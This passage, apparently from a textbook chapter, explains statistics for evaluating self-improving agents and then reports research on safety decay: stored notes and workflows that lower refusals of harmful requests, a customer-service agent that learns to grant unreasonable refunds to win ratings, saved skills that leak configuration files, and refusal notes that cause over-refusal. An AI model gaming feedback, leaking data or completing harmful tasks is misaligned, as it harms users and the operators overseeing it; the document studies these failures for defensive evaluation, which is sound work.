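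If an agent has about a 50% chance of passing a task, its pass-or-fail score on that task has a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the old and new versions attempt different tasks, their variances add up to 0.5. Detecting a 3-point gain then takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.03², or about 4,360 tasks per version.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces this number. A task that both pass or both fail doesn't favor either version, so V is roughly the share of tasks on which they differ. Suppose the new version alone passes 14% of the tasks and the old one alone passes 11%. The difference is still 3 points, but V is about 0.25 and the testers need only about 2,180 tasks. If the versions differ on 10% of the tasks, about 870 are enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V for a pair is usually close to the variance of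 one model alone, so pairing usually cuts the number of tasks needed by about half.

Running each task several times can further reduce the number of tasks needed. Wang found that chance differences between runs of the same task usually add more noise than the choice of tasks. If these differences contribute 0.20 of a V of 0.25, averaging four runs lowers V to 0.05 + 0.20/4 = 0.10, and about 870 tasks are enough. But running two versions four times on each task takes about 7,000 runs, compared with 4,360 for single runs on 2,180 tasks. Repetition is therefore a good choice only when new tasks are hard to write.

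The tasks must also be independent. Ten refund requests that differ only in the customer's name provide much less information than ten different problems. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test tripled when the calculation accounted for several questions sharing each passage.

With 2,000 paired tasks and V = 0.25, the standard error of a difference is the square root of 0.25/2,000, or 1.1 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 points either way. The 7-point gain at equal budget is therefore well supported, with an interval from 4.8 to 9.2. The interval for the 2-point harm from the notes in the updated agent includes zero, and confirming that harm would take about 4,900 tasks. There is stronger evidence that the notes affect the two models differently. With the old code, the notes add 3 points for the old model and subtract 3 for the new one, a gap of 6 points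 with a standard error of about 1.6.

These errors describe one finished agent. Another month of work could have produced different notes, and earlier experiments showed that results with stored notes can vary a lot between runs. To claim that the agent's way of learning works, the testers would have to repeat the whole month several times.

Published comparisons often ignore such errors. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models weren't statistically significant once it corrected for the number of comparisons.

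### The best of many candidates

A developer who tests many candidates and keeps the best also selects for luck. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 50% proposes 100 changes, none of which has any effect. If each resulting version is tested on 200 tasks, the standard error of its score is the square root of 0.25/200, or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 59% even though its true success rate is still 50%.

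If all the candidates attempt the same 200 tasks, an easy set raises all their scores together, so selecting the winner adds less to the gap between them. If half of the variance is shared this way, the winner's advantage falls from about 9 points to about 6.

A short search can also mislead. Among three equally good candidates, chance gives the top scorer an average advantage of 3 points, as much as the shop agent lost on fresh tasks. Choosing the top scorer may still be sensible, because it is likely to be one of the better candidates if they really differ. But the developer should test it again on new tasks before reporting how good it is.

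### How a held-out set wears out

Testing each candidate on held-out tasks doesn't solve the problem if the results influence what the developer tries next. After a few rounds, the agent contains changes the developer kept because they happened to suit those tasks.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains part of this by counting the possible replies. If a developer receives ten yes-or-no verdicts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and each could lead to a different next version. Suppose the test has a one-in-a-million chance of badly misjudging any given version chosen in advance. After ten verdicts, the guaranteed limit on the chance of badly misjudging the next version rises to about one in a thousand. After twenty, the limit exceeds one and guarantees nothing. An exact score contains more information than a verdict, so the limit can rise faster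 if the developer sees scores.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data in *The reusable holdout* (2015). They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half of the time. An imaginary analyst looked for numbers that seemed related to the label in the training data, and kept those that showed the same relationship in the held-out data. A classifier built from 500 of these numbers scored 63% on the held-out set. Because that set had helped choose the numbers, the score was no longer a valid measure of how well the classifier would predict new labels.

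Their solution, Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the held-out set. For each proposal, the program compares the average scores on the training and held-out sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The number of proposals it can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that fail the check can grow only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes an alternative that answers only yes or no.

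Agent benchmarks are usually too small for this method to be convenient. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 4 points with 10,000 held-out records. With only 200 tasks in each set, luck alone would often produce a larger gap between the two scores, and a threshold wide enough to allow for luck would be too wide to check a 3-point gain. It is simpler to keep a final set of tasks secret, use it once, and replace it as soon as anyone changes the agent because of the result. The hidden scores in AIDE² would also have become less reliable, because the search kept reusing them.

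### Losses elsewhere

The shop agent could have got better at the tested requests and worse at others, so the testers also run both versions on 500 tasks that the old agent usually handled well. They can summarize the result with the retention measures for weight updates, but they must first decide how much loss they would accept. Suppose they would accept a loss of up to 2 points.

The new version scores 1 point lower, and the two versions differ on 8% of the tasks. The standard error is the square root of 0.08/500, or 1.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 1.5. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the test hasn't ruled out an unacceptable loss. With the same results on about 3,100 tasks, the largest loss in the interval would be 2 points. The testers should also check each type of task separately for new, serious failures, such as sending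 parcels to old addresses.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach to detect changes in how a model tends to behave. It sets the acceptable difference in advance and first compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model. If the method reports a difference between them, it is too sensitive. The paper also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make many harmless fluctuations look like real changes.

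### Safety after the agent changes

An agent can complete more tasks and become more willing to do harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested safety before and after changes to models, memories and workflows. They also examined the tools that agents make or adopt.

For the memory test, a coding agent fixed ordinary software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor completed the remaining requests, about a quarter of the total. Telling it to treat the strategies only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

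In a simulated customer service job, the agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began using refunds to get good ratings, and its safety collapsed around round 60 of 100. Shao and colleagues also gave seven models hand-written histories in which a questionable action had always earned good feedback. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models followed the pattern in more than 60% of cases, and no model behaved unsafely without the memories. Because people wrote these histories to tempt the models, the result shows that such memories can mislead an agent, but not how often they arise.

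Changing the workflow reduced safety as well. An automatic search for better programming workflows produced one that makes three attempts and picks the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick detailed answers over refusals. Detailed answers to harmful requests can also do more damage. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

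Models that trained on problems they had written themselves also became less safe, even when the problems contained nothing harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

The tool tests have no earlier score, so they show a risk rather than a decline. Agents first made a tool for a harmless job and then reused it where security mattered. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. When agents were told to adopt public software that contained hidden malicious code, the most careful model refused in only 7.3% of cases. Asking it to check for safety beforehand raised its refusal rate to 69.0%.

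*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, the two methods from the Salesforce experiments. The agents collected notes only from harmless tasks. In the ReasoningBank experiment, the researchers also replaced the notes with longer general instructions to keep the context the same length.

| Harmful browser tasks completed (%) | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions instead |
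|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

This swap test for safety shows that most of the harm came from the content of the notes. Notes from completed tasks explain how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Some of the rise in unsafe behavior, however, reflects competence rather than willingness. In up to 17% of the browser cases that turned unsafe, and up to 39% of the household ones, the notes had mainly helped the agent produce its output in a usable format. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

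*MemEvoBench* (2026) found a similar effect when it removed the accumulated memory, as harmful requests then succeeded much less often. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since included memory and tool tests based on those of Shao and colleagues in a broader risk assessment.

A harmful habit can also outlast the request that caused it. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save the procedure as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the usual scripts, and the agent includes the one that leaks the files. Mao and colleagues ran 21 combinations of agents and learning methods through alternating malicious and harmless tasks, then deleted everything except the saved skills. All 21 had saved unsafe skills,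 and 15 caused harm on new, harmless tasks. Checking skills when the agent saved them and again when it retrieved them lowered the rate of such harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. All the agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the rates may differ for other models.

Other evidence suggests that changing the harness often matters less. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Gringras of six leading models in four configurations, with 62,808 test cases. The choice of harness had little effect on measured safety once the test format stayed the same. Safety comparisons should therefore keep the question format constant, because a change in format can look like a change in behavior. The configurations were fixed, so the study doesn't show that an agent remains safe as its notes accumulate.

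### Records, reversals and repeated safety tests

A developer can undo a harmful change only if the right records exist. The last column below is a reasonable schedule based on these experiments, not an established standard.

| Change | What to record | How to undo it | When to repeat safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training data, settings and a copy of the old weights | Restore the old copy, which also discards later updates | After every update |
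| Notes and skills | The text, the task it came from and every use | Remove the entry and everything derived from it, or restore an earlier store | At regular intervals with the notes loaded, and after unusual feedback |
| Tools | Code, source and permissions | Remove the tool and anything that relies on it | When a tool is added or gets a new use or permission |
| Prompts, workflows and control code | Every version and the results that justified it | Return to the last accepted version | After any change that can affect many tasks |

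The system in *Practice Makes Unsafe* records where each skill came from and how it has changed, which makes it easier to find everything derived from a bad skill. One version can also quarantine a doubtful skill and restore it later, which is useful when a skill combines a good procedure with one unsafe step.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that blocking a harmful action usually leaves the memory or workflow that led to the action unchanged, so the agent may try again. Restoring last month's notes doesn't recover refunds that the shop has already paid. If the developer restores the old notes but keeps the new model, nobody may have tested that combination for safety. The factorial comparison showed that the same notes can help one model and hurt another, so the developer shouldn't assume that an earlier safety result still applies.

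A safety test can also miss rare failures. If the new agent causes no harm in 300 independent test cases, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time.

### What no set of tests can certify

More tests lower that limit, but certainty about every future case requires a different kind of knowledge. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies when a learner that can ask a teacher for the right answer to chosen inputs can stop asking and be certain that it will always be right.

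In a small example, the inputs are whole numbers, and a hidden rule depends only on a number's last three binary digits. Reading these digits from right to left turns 3 into (1, 1, 0) and 6 into (0, 1, 1). Each possible rule selects a subset of the three positions, adds the digits there, and answers 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. There are eight such rules. Rule A adds the first two digits, and rule B uses only the third.

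| Input | Digits, right to left | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

A learner that follows rule B would pass the tests on 3, 5 and 6 even if rule A were correct, and then fail on 1. The test on 6 was wasted because, under all eight rules, the answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5. This is because adding the binary digits of 3 and 5, and writing 0 whenever a sum is 2, gives the digits of 6. The answers for 3 and 5 reduce the possible rules from eight to four to two, and the answer for 6 rules out neither of the remaining two.

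Asking about 1 instead of 6 identifies the rule. If the teacher answers 1, the rule uses the first digit. The answer for 3 is 0, so the rule must also use the second digit to make the sum even. The answer for 5 is 1, so it can't use the third. Only rule A remains, so after three questions the learner will be right about every whole number. Lu proves more generally that the answers determine the output for a new input only if its digits can be built from those of the tested inputs in this way. A learner may guess the right rule earlier, but it can't be certain.

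The certainty comes from knowing in advance that the rule is one of these eight. Lu also proves that no general procedure can always find a set of inputs sufficient to tell arbitrary programs apart, even when only two candidates remain. For example, suppose one candidate always answers 0, and the other answers 1 on input t if some third program stops within t steps, and 0 otherwise. A procedure that could always find a sufficient set of inputs whenever the candidates differ could be used to determine whether the third program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

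An agent can still improve, and testers can still measure how often it fails. In one of Lu's experiments, the inputs needed to identify the rule exactly were rare. A learner that waited to see enough of them could stop asking in only 4.8% of trials. One that accepted an error rate of up to 2% stopped in 90.7% of trials, and its actual error rate averaged 0.3%. The shop's testers are in a similar position. Nobody can list every rule that the agent might be following, so their 2,000 tasks can support a claim about how often it succeeds on similar requests, but can't guarantee that it will succeed on the next one.
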